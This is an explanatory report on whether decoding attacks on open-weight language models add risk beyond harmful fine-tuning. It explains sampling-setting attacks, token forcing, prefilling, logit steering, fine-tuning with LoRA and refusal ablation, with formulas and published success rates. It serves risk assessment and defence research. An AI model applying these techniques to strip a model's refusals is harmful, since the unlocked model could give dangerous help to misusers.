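# Do decoding attacks on open-weight language models add risk when the models can be fine-tuned?

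## What is marginal risk, and what can anyone with the weights already do?

An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Before releasing these models, developers usually train them to decline harmful requests. Anyone with the weights can undo that by training the model further on their own examples, which is called harmful fine-tuning. In a decoding attack, they instead leave the weights unchanged and get harmful output by interfering with decoding, the procedure that turns the model's scores for possible next words into text.

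The marginal risk of a decoding attack is the risk it adds beyond what the same person could have done without it. The term is familiar from the debate over whether developers should release weights at all.

### How an open-weight model produces text

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from August 2025, has about 117 billion weights. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it fits on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller gpt-oss-20b runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* prefers the term "open-weight" to "open source" because most developers of such models keep the training code and data private. Closed models stay on the company's servers, and people use them through an app or a programming interface. A company can change or withdraw a closed model at any time, but it cannot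 recall weights that people have already downloaded.

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. The gpt-oss models choose from a vocabulary of 201,088. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out the cycle:

1. The model processes the prompt and everything written so far, and computes a raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary.
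2. A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one.
3. The decoding procedure picks a token.
4. The software appends that token to the text, and the cycle starts again until a stop token or a length limit ends it.

If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, softmax gives it the probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature, a number that, as *Read the Room Before Your Model Generates* (2026) explains, controls how sharp the distribution is. A low temperature concentrates probability on the leading tokens and a high one spreads it out. There are several common rules for picking the token. In their survey of decoding methods, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, describe greedy search, which always takes the most probable token, and sampling, which draws one at random in proportion to its probability. Sampling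 often comes with a cut-off, so that only the most probable few tokens take part in the draw.

The weights determine the logits for any given text, but the picking rule is ordinary software around the model, and whoever runs the model chooses it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only two first tokens are possible after a harmful request: one that opens a refusal, with a logit of 5, and one that opens an answer, with a logit of 2. At a temperature of 1, the model refuses about 95% of the time. At a temperature of 2, it refuses about 82% of the time. If someone keeps the temperature at 1 but adds 4 to the second logit before softmax, refusals fall to about 27%. The weights are identical in all three cases. Because each chosen token becomes part of the text that the model processes next, a different first token can change everything after it.

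### Refusal training and outside filters

Refusal training adjusts the weights so that the tokens that begin a refusal score highly after a harmful request. It comes late in development. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on trillions of tokens of text before teaching it to decline a wide range of requests and to withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point to evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during that earlier training on text. Refusal training mostly leaves this knowledge in place. To keep it out of the model, a developer has to act sooner and remove hazardous text from the training data, as OpenAI did with some material on biological weapons and related dangers. A method that only gets past refusals can therefore extract no more than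 the model already knows, whereas fine-tuning can also teach it something new.

Companies that serve closed models use separate programs to screen what users send and what the model returns, and their staff can suspend accounts. None of this constrains someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer. The filters are separate software that a local user can leave out, and Casper and colleagues call such tools trivial to disable. OpenAI accordingly tells businesses that build on gpt-oss that they may need to add their own safeguards to match those in its hosted products. People who rent an open-weight model from a hosting company are a partial exception, because the host knows which model it is serving and can monitor or filter its use, as Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues observe.

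### The routes to harmful output

Someone with the weights, then, faces the model's refusals and little else. The ways around them differ in what the person changes.

| Route | What changes | Decoding attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The wording of the request | No |
| Decoding | The scores, the picking rule or the first words of the answer | Yes |
| Activations | The model's internal signals while it runs | No (tampering) |
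| Weights | The trained parameters | No (tampering) |
| Modified model | Nothing; the user downloads a copy that someone else has altered | No |

The decoding row covers three techniques. The simplest changes the temperature or the rule for picking each token. Logit steering shifts the next-token scores during generation, often using smaller models. Those smaller models may have been trained not to refuse, but the target's weights stay as released. Prefilling fixes the first words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. It counts here as a decoding attack because the attacker chooses tokens that the decoding procedure would otherwise have picked, though it could also be classed as a prompt attack, since it only adds text.

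Activations are the intermediate values that a network computes between its input and its logits. Researchers have found an internal direction linked to refusal. Removing it, a technique called refusal ablation or "abliteration", needs no training but still counts as tampering, which means any change to a model's weights or activations. Wang and colleagues similarly treat prompting, manipulation of internal states and decoding as separate families of control. In the last row of the table, someone else has already removed the safeguards. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable them.

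Security researchers often rank these routes by depth of access. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) ranks optimised prompts as the shallowest, then control over decoding, then retraining, which has the longest-lasting effects. The ranking is informative about closed models, because their providers can grant one level of access and withhold the next. But anyone who has downloaded a model's weights has the access needed both to steer its logits and to retrain it. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) defines the standard "white-box" attacker as someone who can run the model locally, modify any parameter and fine-tune it.

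### Defining marginal risk

Let $B$ be the set of routes that people already have and $a$ a further route. Write $H$ for the total harm that results from misuse and $E$ for its expected value. The marginal risk of $a$ is

$$MR(a \mid B) = E[H \mid B \cup \{a\}] - E[H \mid B]$$

that is, the expected harm with $a$ available, minus the expected harm without it. It differs from absolute risk, the total amount. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, note that marginal risk is generally the easier of the two to measure, because catastrophes are rare and analysts can often make a sound comparison between two situations without knowing the probability of disaster in either.

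The answer depends on $B$. Suppose a hundred people would misuse a model, and forty of them can carry out a decoding attack. If the only alternative is a prompt that never works, decoding attacks add forty misusers. If thirty-eight of the forty could just as well download a modified model, the same attack with the same success rate adds only two.

A slightly more general version shows where any added harm has to come from. Let $u_i(r)$ be the harm that person $i$ can be expected to do by route $r$, after allowing for the chance that the person gives up, gets caught or receives a useless answer. If everyone takes the route with the highest value, then

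$$MR(a \mid B) = \sum_i \max\left(0,\; u_i(a) - \max_{r \in B} u_i(r)\right)$$

A decoding attack adds risk only through people for whom it beats every alternative, because it takes less effort, is harder to detect or gives better answers. If everyone has some other route at least as good, the sum is zero even for an attack that always works. The formula is a simplification, because it leaves out people who combine routes and relies on misusers choosing well. Someone who picks the most convenient method and gets worse answers from it may do less harm than before, so a new route could even lower the total.

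### Two baselines

Discussions of marginal risk often confuse two baselines. One is what people can already do by fine-tuning a public model, which is the baseline for measuring how much risk decoding attacks add. The other is what people can do without that model, using search engines, textbooks and other models and technologies already released, which is the baseline for measuring how much risk publishing the model adds.

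Most of the policy literature on marginal risk concerns the release of a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines marginal risk as the extent to which a release raises societal risk beyond that from existing models or other technologies. OpenAI applied this kind of test to gpt-oss-120b. It fine-tuned the model adversarially to see how dangerous it could become in biology, then compared the result with other open models as released. On most of the evaluations, at least one existing model came close to the fine-tuned version, and OpenAI concluded that the release would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

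The result of such a comparison also depends on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a world without modern AI from a world that contains the riskiest models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they mean. A model that adds a lot of risk compared with the pre-AI baseline may add almost none compared with the post-AI one. Analysts also have to decide whether to include closed models in the baseline. Semafor reported in August 2026 that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found the best open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. AISI considers that lag valuable because defenders can use the strongest closed systems to prepare before similar skills become available without the same safeguards. An analyst who treats a closed model as if it were already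 open leaves out this preparation time.

The two baselines can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. Suppose a developer releases the weights of a model far more capable than any other available. The release may add a great deal of risk, while decoding attacks on the model may add none because people can get the same help by fine-tuning it. Now suppose an old, weak model resists fine-tuning. A decoding attack might be the only way past its refusals, but it would do little additional harm because people can download better models. Evidence that a release is low-risk is therefore not evidence about which route into the model matters most. Below, $B$ means the other routes into the same model unless otherwise specified.

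### The Kapoor and Bommasani framework applied to decoding

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed procedure for estimating marginal risk. The procedure adapts threat modelling from computer security to compare open models with closed ones or with older technology. Its six steps can also compare decoding attacks with other routes, such as fine-tuning, if "decoding attacks" replaces "open foundation models" in each step.

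1. *Threat identification.* The analyst names the misuse, the people behind it and their resources. For decoding attacks this means saying who would run a model locally and alter its decoding, and to what end, since a lone hobbyist and a criminal group have different alternatives.
2. *Existing risk.* This is the harm that occurs anyway, which here covers whatever people can already do to the same model with prompts, fine-tuning, refusal ablation and modified copies.
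3. *Existing defences.* Spam filters, laws and the screening of DNA orders mostly act on what a person does with a model's output, so they work about equally well whether that output came from a decoding attack or a fine-tuned model.
4. *Evidence of marginal risk.* A high success rate for a decoding attack is not enough; the analyst needs a comparison with fine-tuning on the same model and the same requests.
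5. *Ease of defending against the new risk.* A developer cannot patch copies that people have already downloaded, so a defence against decoding attacks has to go into the weights before release, where later fine-tuning may strip it out.
6. *Uncertainty and assumptions.* The analyst states which routes went into $B$ and what would change the result, for instance a future model that withstands fine-tuning better than it withstands decoding attacks.

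Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They also judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated discovery of software flaws. That was in early 2024, however, and AISI reports that two closed models from April 2026 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it has seen. For sexualised images of real people made without consent, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable. Part of their reasoning bears directly on the choice between decoding attacks and fine-tuning, because they note that people with no expertise can use a model once someone else has fine-tuned it for the purpose and published it.

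The framework's designers acknowledge that it covers only known threats and provides no way to weigh the risks of a release against its benefits. Even a careful estimate from it is therefore not enough to decide whether to publish a model.

### The sceptical argument

A sceptic about decoding attacks can argue as follows. Later sections test the premises.

1. Harmful fine-tuning is cheap.
2. It removes refusals.
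3. It leaves the model's capability intact.
4. Anyone able to alter a model's decoding could fine-tune it instead, or download a copy that someone else has fine-tuned.

Therefore decoding attacks add little or no expected harm.

Evidence supports the opening premises. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects several demonstrations, including one in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's open-weight model Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. On the third premise, researchers at the safety organisation FAR.AI reported in *Illusory Safety* (2025) that they could strip the safeguards from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, while preserving the quality of its responses. These results come from particular models and methods. If a decoding attack costs even less than fine-tuning, the saving creates marginal risk only when it brings in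 people whom the price of fine-tuning would have kept out.

The fourth premise is more doubtful than it looks, because a person who holds the weights is free to fine-tune them but may lack the hardware or know-how. *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024), which introduced a form of logit steering, presents avoiding resource-intensive fine-tuning as an advantage of the method. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI, sorts potential misusers into four tiers. Ordinary users rely on published jailbreaks and ready-made tools and do not modify weights. Skilled developers can fine-tune on a single machine, professional teams can fully retrain a model, and well-resourced actors have computing power comparable to that of the model's developer. Running and fine-tuning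 the largest models both take substantial computing power, which concentrates the risk among the better resourced.

Users in the bottom tier can't fine-tune a model themselves, so the premise holds for them only because they can download one that someone else has modified. Tse and colleagues make the same point about their tiers, noting that a capable team can remove the safeguards once and publish the result for ordinary users to run. This only helps people who want a model for which such a copy exists. Before the first good modified copy of a new model appears, or when a model is too obscure for anyone to modify, a ready-made decoding tool may let ordinary users do something they otherwise couldn't.

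Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion does not quite follow, because none of them concerns detection. Fine-tuning on rented machines or downloading a modified model from a public site may leave records that a private change to the decoding software does not. Someone who wants to avoid leaving those records could prefer a decoding attack even when fine-tuning is cheap, thorough and within reach. The sceptic therefore needs a fifth premise, that decoding attacks are no harder to detect than fine-tuning or downloading a modified model.

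## How do decoding attacks work, and how often do they succeed?

Refusal training makes a harmful answer unlikely but not impossible. Decoding attacks exploit this in four main ways, listed roughly from least to most intrusive: changing the sampling settings, forcing or suppressing particular tokens, prefilling the start of the answer, and steering the logits throughout generation.

### Changing the sampling settings

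The mildest attack leaves the model's scores for possible next tokens unchanged and alters only how the software picks a token from them. Huang and colleagues, who introduced it in 2023, gave chat models the same harmful requests at many temperatures and sampling cut-offs, then kept whichever answer an automatic scorer rated most harmful.

This works partly because a higher temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance, and partly because the attacker gets many tries. If each attempt has an independent probability $p$ of producing a harmful answer, the probability of at least one in $K$ attempts is

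$$1-(1-p)^K$$

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the example of a request that has a 1% chance of succeeding on each attempt. Over 90 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 60%.

The number of tries seems to matter more than the temperature. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, given one try per request, gave harmful answers to 16% of requests when it always took the most probable token and 12% when it sampled randomly. With a thousand tries, the figure rose to 61% at a moderate temperature and 71% at a higher one. Even higher temperatures made the text less coherent, which limits how far an attacker can raise the temperature.

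The attack can also fail when the model has a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the software places before the user's message. Zhao and colleagues, in *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, note that Huang and colleagues reported no success when a system prompt was present. But a system prompt offers little protection here, because someone who runs the model at home can delete it.

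### Forcing and suppressing tokens

A more direct approach is to change the logits of a few chosen tokens, raising one so far that the software is almost certain to pick it. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models*, used this to force the answer to open with a short agreeing phrase. They also forced the opposite word whenever the model was about to write one from a list of negative terms. Huang and colleagues lowered the logits of common refusal words, according to Rachidy, Hmamouche and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Deflection*.

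Zhang and colleagues tested their method on four models with six or seven billion parameters, using AdvBench, a common test set of 520 harmful instructions. A separate language model classified between 69% and 91% of the answers as harmful. Most of the effect came from the forced opening, which reached 64% to 84% on its own, compared with 30% to 71% for word replacement alone.

Forcing a one-word opening succeeded 33% of the time on a variant of Llama 2, while the full method reached 69% on the same variant. Zhao and colleagues cite the 33% figure for Llama 2 as evidence that forcing an opening is a weak attack.

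Forcing words can also make the answer less accurate. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, word replacement turned a warning about insider trading into advice on how to do it, but the output also included the false claim that insider trading is legal in many countries.

### Prefilling

Prefilling has the same effect as a forced opening but needs no change to the logits, because the attacker supplies the opening as text. If $x$ is the request and $\hat{y}_{1:k}$ the supplied opening of $k$ tokens, the model draws its first token of its own from

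$$P(y_{k+1} \mid x, \hat{y}_{1:k})$$

instead of starting from $P(y_1 \mid x)$, where refusal is almost certain.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured how long the prefilled opening has to be for the attack to work. They had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 write harmful answers to 330 requests, then gave Llama 2 7B Chat the beginnings of those answers to continue. Without prefilling, the model produced almost no answers that GPT-4 judged harmful. Prefilling five tokens raised the share to 42%, ten to 52% and forty to 57%, so most of the effect came from the first few words.

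Prefilling requires a suitable opening for the model's response. Zhao and colleagues argue that writing one for every request takes a lot of work, and that large models may refuse even after a carefully written one. They describe their method, logit steering, as an automated version of prefilling.

### Logit steering

Logit steering adjusts the target model's token scores at every step, and it takes the adjustments from other models instead of a fixed list of words. Zhao and colleagues posted their version as a preprint in 2024 and published it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. It uses three models, which normally have to share a vocabulary: the large target, a small model with its refusals intact, and a copy of the small model altered so that it no longer refuses. At each step, all three compute probabilities for the next token. The attack raises a token's probability in the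 large model if the altered small model gives that token a higher probability than the unaltered one does.

Let $P_L$ be the large model's probability for a token $y$, given the request and the text so far. Let $P_U$ and $P_A$ be the probabilities from the unaltered and altered small models. The new probability is

$$\tilde{P}(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, P_L(y) \left(\frac{P_A(y)}{P_U(y)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

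where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the attack and $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. In logarithms, the multiplication becomes addition: the attack adds $\alpha$ times the difference between the two small models to the large model's own score.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that only two first tokens are possible, one that begins a refusal and one that begins to comply.

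| | Refusal | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Large model | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Unaltered small model | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Altered small model | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Large model after steering, α = 1 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Large model after steering, α = 1.5 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

At $\alpha = 1$, compliance gets a weight of $0.05 \times 0.9/0.1 = 0.45$ and refusal a weight of $0.95 \times 0.1/0.9 \approx 0.106$. Dividing each weight by their sum gives compliance a probability of about 0.81. At $\alpha = 1.5$, the two ratios are raised to the power 1.5, and the probability rises to about 0.97.

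The outcome depends on the probability that the large model gives to refusal. If that probability were 0.999 instead of 0.95, the same two small models would raise compliance to only about 8% at $\alpha = 1$ and 42% at $\alpha = 1.5$. When the small models give a token the same probability, the ratio is 1 and steering leaves the token's weight unchanged.

The formula can be numerically unstable because it divides by a probability that can be close to zero. If the unaltered small model gives an irrelevant token almost no chance and the altered one gives it slightly more, the ratio can be enormous and the text can become irrelevant. Lu, Guo and Kong (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs via Calibration*, show that the formula with $\alpha = 1$ belongs to a wider family of rules for combining forecasts. Adding differences in probability instead of multiplying by ratios is more stable but can adjust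 the probabilities too little, so they propose a hybrid of the two.

### Why a few tokens are enough

These attacks are much more effective because the model is usually less likely to refuse in the middle of an answer than at the start. Refusal training changes the model's probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of the answer and leaves the later ones much as they were, which Qi and colleagues call shallow safety alignment.

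They describe an extreme case. If $h$ is a harmful answer and $h_1$ its first token, then

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x) \times P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Training could reduce the probability of a harmful answer's first token to zero but leave the probability of the rest, given that token, at one. The model would then look safe in ordinary testing because it would never begin the answer, but it would always complete the answer for anyone who supplied the first token.

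Real models are less extreme but show the same pattern. Llama 2 7B Chat opened with one of two stock refusal phrases in 96% of its answers to harmful requests. Qi and colleagues prefilled refusal phrases into the answers of the base model, which has had no refusal training. Its rate of harmful answers fell from 69% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. Much of a model's apparent safety can therefore come from the opening words of its answers alone.

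Zhao and colleagues approached the question from the other direction, by measuring how far a safe model and an unsafe one differ at each point in a harmful answer. They used Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions. If $P_t$ and $Q_t$ are the safe and unsafe models' distributions for token $t$, the divergence is

$$D_{KL}(P_t \parallel Q_t) = \sum_y P_t(y) \log \frac{P_t(y)}{Q_t(y)}$$

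Zhao and colleagues made the unsafe model by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat to answer harmful questions. At each step, they gave both models the text the unsafe model had written so far, and they averaged the results over 500 questions. The gap between the models was widest at the start and shrank as the answer grew. The models shared about half of their ten most likely tokens at the beginning and more than 60% later on.

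This is also why a small model can steer a large one without writing the whole answer for it. As the two small models' probabilities converge, the ratio in the steering formula approaches 1 and the large model increasingly follows its own probabilities. Zhao and colleagues found that the steered models' answers shared little wording with the small unsafe model's, but scored 0.79 to 0.87 out of 1 on a measure of similarity in meaning.

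Qi and colleagues trace the problem to the training data. People who write examples of refusals have no reason to write an answer that starts helpfully and then turns into a refusal. Later training, which rewards or penalises answers the model itself has written, has the same gap, because a model that nearly always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful continuation to penalise.

They tested this explanation by training Llama 2 7B Chat further on synthetic answers that began harmfully and then switched to a refusal. The success rate of prefilling attacks fell from 42–57% to 3–5%. On MaliciousInstruct, a set of 100 harmful requests, the success rate of attacks that change the sampling settings fell from 84% to 1%. These results are good evidence that shallowness caused much of the weakness, at least in this model.

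Deeper refusals do not stop every decoding attack, however. Rachidy and colleagues point out that an attacker who alters the logits at every step can suppress a late refusal as easily as an early one. They instead train the model to answer a harmless question on a related topic, which leaves no refusal words to suppress. They report that this lowered attack success rates considerably while preserving performance on ordinary requests. In Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*, Prateek Mittal, one of Qi's co-authors, calls deeper alignment necessary but not sufficient. In October 2026, *ShallowDefend* still described current models as usually having shallow alignment.

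Fine-tuning also exploits shallow alignment. Qi and colleagues found that harmful fine-tuning changes the first few tokens the most. A model that refuses only in its opening words is therefore likely to be vulnerable to both fine-tuning and decoding attacks, and an attacker who can fine-tune it gains little from also interfering with decoding.

### Results on Llama 2

The best-known success rates for logit steering come from tests on Llama 2, a 2023 model family. They are now mainly of historical interest, but few other results compare several decoding attacks. Zhao and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no phrase from a list of refusals. GPT-4 separately rated a random 30% of the answers for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5.

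| Attack | 13B, AdvBench | 70B, AdvBench | 70B, MaliciousInstruct | GPT-4 rating (70B, AdvBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 0.2% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Best temperature | 94.0% | 80.3% | 99.0% | 1.75 |
| Best cut-off by rank | 95.9% | 61.9% | 86.0% | 1.13 |
| Best cut-off by probability | 94.8% | 61.3% | 92.0% | 1.23 |
| Steering, base model as helper | 39.8% | 35.7% | 35.0% | 3.36 |
| Steering, fine-tuned helper | 99.4% | 99.2% | 100% | 4.07 |

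Steering with a fine-tuned helper succeeded at least 99% of the time on both request sets, while the best sampling changes succeeded 61% to 96% of the time on AdvBench. With a system prompt in place, steering still succeeded at least 96.5% of the time. The small fine-tuned model already answered 96.5% of AdvBench requests by itself, so steering added few answers, but it improved their quality. GPT-4 rated the steered 70B model's answers 4.07 on average, compared with 3.47 for the small model's. Steering the 70B model with a pruned helper of 1.3 billion parameters still succeeded on 74% of AdvBench requests.

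Zhao and colleagues also reported success rates of 99% or more against Vicuna, Baichuan 2 and InternLM. These rates are weaker evidence of the attack's effect, because the models refused much less often to begin with. By the same measure, Vicuna 13B complied with 85% of AdvBench requests without any attack, and InternLM 20B with 92%.

The marginal risk of decoding attacks depends on how they compare with fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned three 13B models on 100 harmful examples each and compared them with steered versions of the same models.

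| Model | Fine-tuned, AdvBench | Steered, AdvBench | Fine-tuned, MaliciousInstruct | Steered, MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 93.7% | 99.4% | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| Vicuna 13B | 97.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Baichuan 2 13B | 97.9% | 99.2% | 100% | 100% |

Steering succeeded at least as often as fine-tuning in all six comparisons, and its outputs scored higher on an automatic measure of harm in five. But the largest difference in success rate was under six percentage points, because the fine-tuned models already refused so few requests. The comparison may also be biased towards steering, because Zhao and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1.5, which exaggerates the difference between the small models, but gave the fine-tuned models only one fixed and fairly short course of training. The results show that steering could match a basic fine-tuning attack on these models, but not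 that it can do something fine-tuning can't.

### How newer models fare

Decoding attacks still work on later models, although the evidence is patchier. Zhao and colleagues steered Llama 3 70B with a jailbroken 8B model and succeeded on more than 95% of MaliciousInstruct requests. Lu and colleagues tested steering on Llama 3.3 70B and on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which they describe as safety-hardened. Their hybrid rule succeeded more often than earlier methods, with the clearest improvement on gpt-oss-120b. This suggests that stronger refusal training made the original formula less effective but did not prevent steering. Prefilling also still works. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) reports harmful answers from every recent open-weight model tested, though some reasoning models were more resistant than others.

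Newer models can look very safe when tested once but much less safe when tested many times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to at most 1.6% of 313 requests when it answered each one once, always choosing the most likely token. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request at an ordinary temperature, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. A version of Llama 3 8B with an extra defence did better in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, where a thousand tries raised the share of requests that got a harmful answer from 1% to only 13%.

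For some requests, a model will comply within a few tries. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) examined 454 pairings of a model and a prompt in which the model had complied at least once. The median number of tries until the model first complied was two, and in 69% of the pairings it complied within five. These figures exclude pairings in which the model never complied, so they aren't a success rate for harmful requests in general.

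### What a success rate measures

An attack's measured success rate depends on how answers are judged. Zhao and colleagues' main measure was keyword matching, which counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, so nonsense and off-topic answers can pass. Nguyen and colleagues found an extreme case with a different kind of attack, which translates requests into languages that are rare in training data. Its success rate was 96% by keyword matching, but 2.7% when a language model judged the answers by stricter criteria. Of the 50 answers they reviewed from one model, 31 were just the request translated back into English.

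They found a similar but smaller gap for repeated sampling. With one try per request, Llama 2 7B refused all 50 of their requests. With 100 tries per request at a common default temperature, at least one try succeeded for every request according to keyword matching, and for half of the requests according to the stricter judge.

The Llama 2 results above contain the same discrepancy. The best rank cut-off had a 62% success rate on AdvBench requests with the 70B model, but GPT-4 rated the answers 1.13 on average, barely above the score for a clear refusal. If 62% of the answers had scored at least 3, the average would have been above 2.2. Most of these successes were probably not harmful answers, so the gap between sampling changes and steering is wider than it appears from the success rates.

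Keyword matching can also miss harmful answers. By that measure, steering with the base model as helper succeeded only 36% of the time, but its average GPT-4 rating was 3.36. Even if every success had scored 5 and every failure 1, the average would have been only about 2.4, so GPT-4 must have rated many answers that contained a refusal phrase as harmful. Zhang and colleagues saw keyword matching miss harmful content when models added disclaimers to it. Forcing the opening alone succeeded against Vicuna 41% of the time by keyword matching and 81% according to the judge model. The GPT-4 ratings are also only a rough guide, since Zhao and colleagues report a few for other attacks that fall below 1, the bottom of the scale.

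Using a language model as judge avoids some of these errors, but results vary between judges. A classifier that Nguyen and colleagues tested gave one attack based on fictional scenarios a success rate of zero, while their stricter judge gave it 37%. For the translation attack, the classifier gave 63% and the stricter judge 2.7%, so neither gave consistently lower rates. Different judges and request sets may also explain why single-try results for Llama 3.1 8B were 1.6% in one study and 16% in another.

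A judge's mistakes matter more when an attack gets many tries. If a judge wrongly labels 1% of harmless answers as harmful, and its errors are independent, a model that gives 100 harmless answers to each request will still be counted as giving a harmful answer to about 63% of requests. Unequal numbers of tries can also distort comparisons between attacks. When Nguyen and colleagues changed how many answers two prompt attacks could generate and how one of them searched, the attack that had led by 32 percentage points fell 50 points behind the other.

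Human checks would help, but the available ones are limited. Zhao and colleagues had two people rate each of 100 answers from a steered Llama 2 13B, and the raters agreed completely with keyword matching on whether the attack had succeeded. However, the attack succeeded on 99% of that request set, so the check included almost no failures on which people and keywords might have disagreed. The human ratings of the answers' harmfulness correlated only moderately with GPT-4's, at 0.47.

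Even a judge that recognises every refusal may not know whether an answer is correct. The criteria that Nguyen and colleagues used, from a benchmark called StrongREJECT, give a refusal zero and score any other answer by how specific and convincing it is:

$$\text{score} = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

Here $r$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and $s$ and $c$ are ratings from 1 to 5 for specificity and convincingness. The formula doesn't measure accuracy, so detailed and confident instructions can receive the maximum score even if they would fail in practice.

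## How thoroughly does fine-tuning remove refusals, and who has already done it?

Zhao and colleagues compared logit steering with fine-tuning on three 13B models. Logit steering scored a few points higher, but they gave fine-tuning only one short run. A determined misuser can fine-tune a model many times and keep the best result, or download one that somebody else has already modified, so a decoding attack adds risk only where it works better than those alternatives.

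### How training removes refusals

In harmful fine-tuning, a typical training example pairs a request $x$ that the model would normally decline with an answer $y$ that complies. The training software calculates how unlikely the model finds that answer,

$$L = -\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is the answer's token number $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. It then adjusts the weights slightly in whichever direction makes $L$ smaller. Many repetitions make compliant answers likely, even to requests that were not among the examples.

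Removing refusals takes little training because only a small part of each example answer is improbable under the model. Each training step pushes up the logit of the example's next token in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model currently gives that token. Suppose the model gives the first word of a compliant answer a probability of 5%, and each later word 60% given the words before it. The push is then 0.95 on the first word and 0.4 on each later word. Training therefore acts most strongly on the opening, where refusal training made most of its changes. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites one study in which roughly a hundred examples were enough to remove refusals, and another in which even harmless examples weakened them.

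Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals without harmful training examples. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, a study of modified models, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) distinguish training data that contains harmful answers from ordinary conversations with every refusal deleted, which teach the model to answer whatever it receives. Among the models whose makers named their data, 454 were trained on data with harmful answers and 183 on the filtered conversations.

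Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which takes far more memory than running the model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of that burden by freezing the released weights and training a small correction to them. If $W$ is one of the model's weight matrices, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, LoRA replaces it with

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $r$ is small. Only $A$ and $B$ change during training. For a matrix of 4,000 by 4,000, an $r$ of 10 means training 80,000 numbers instead of 16 million. Afterwards the attacker can add $BA$ to $W$ for good, and the modified model runs as fast as the original.

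Most modified models are trained with LoRA or a similar method that updates only a small set of parameters. Lin and colleagues found 562 modified models whose makers described how they had trained them. Of these, 523 used such a method and 27 used full fine-tuning.

### How refusal ablation differs

Refusal ablation needs no example answers, only the single internal direction that largely governs whether the model refuses. A model's activations at any stage form a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If $\hat r$ is the refusal direction in that space, written as a vector of length one, ablation removes from each activation $h$ the part that lies along it:

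$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r$$

In two dimensions, with $\hat r$ as the horizontal axis, the activation (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). The subtraction leaves everything at right angles to the refusal direction unchanged, so the rest of the model's behaviour can survive. An attacker can do the subtraction while the model runs, or edit the weights once so that the model no longer produces anything in that direction. Editing the weights produces a file that other people can download and use like any other model.

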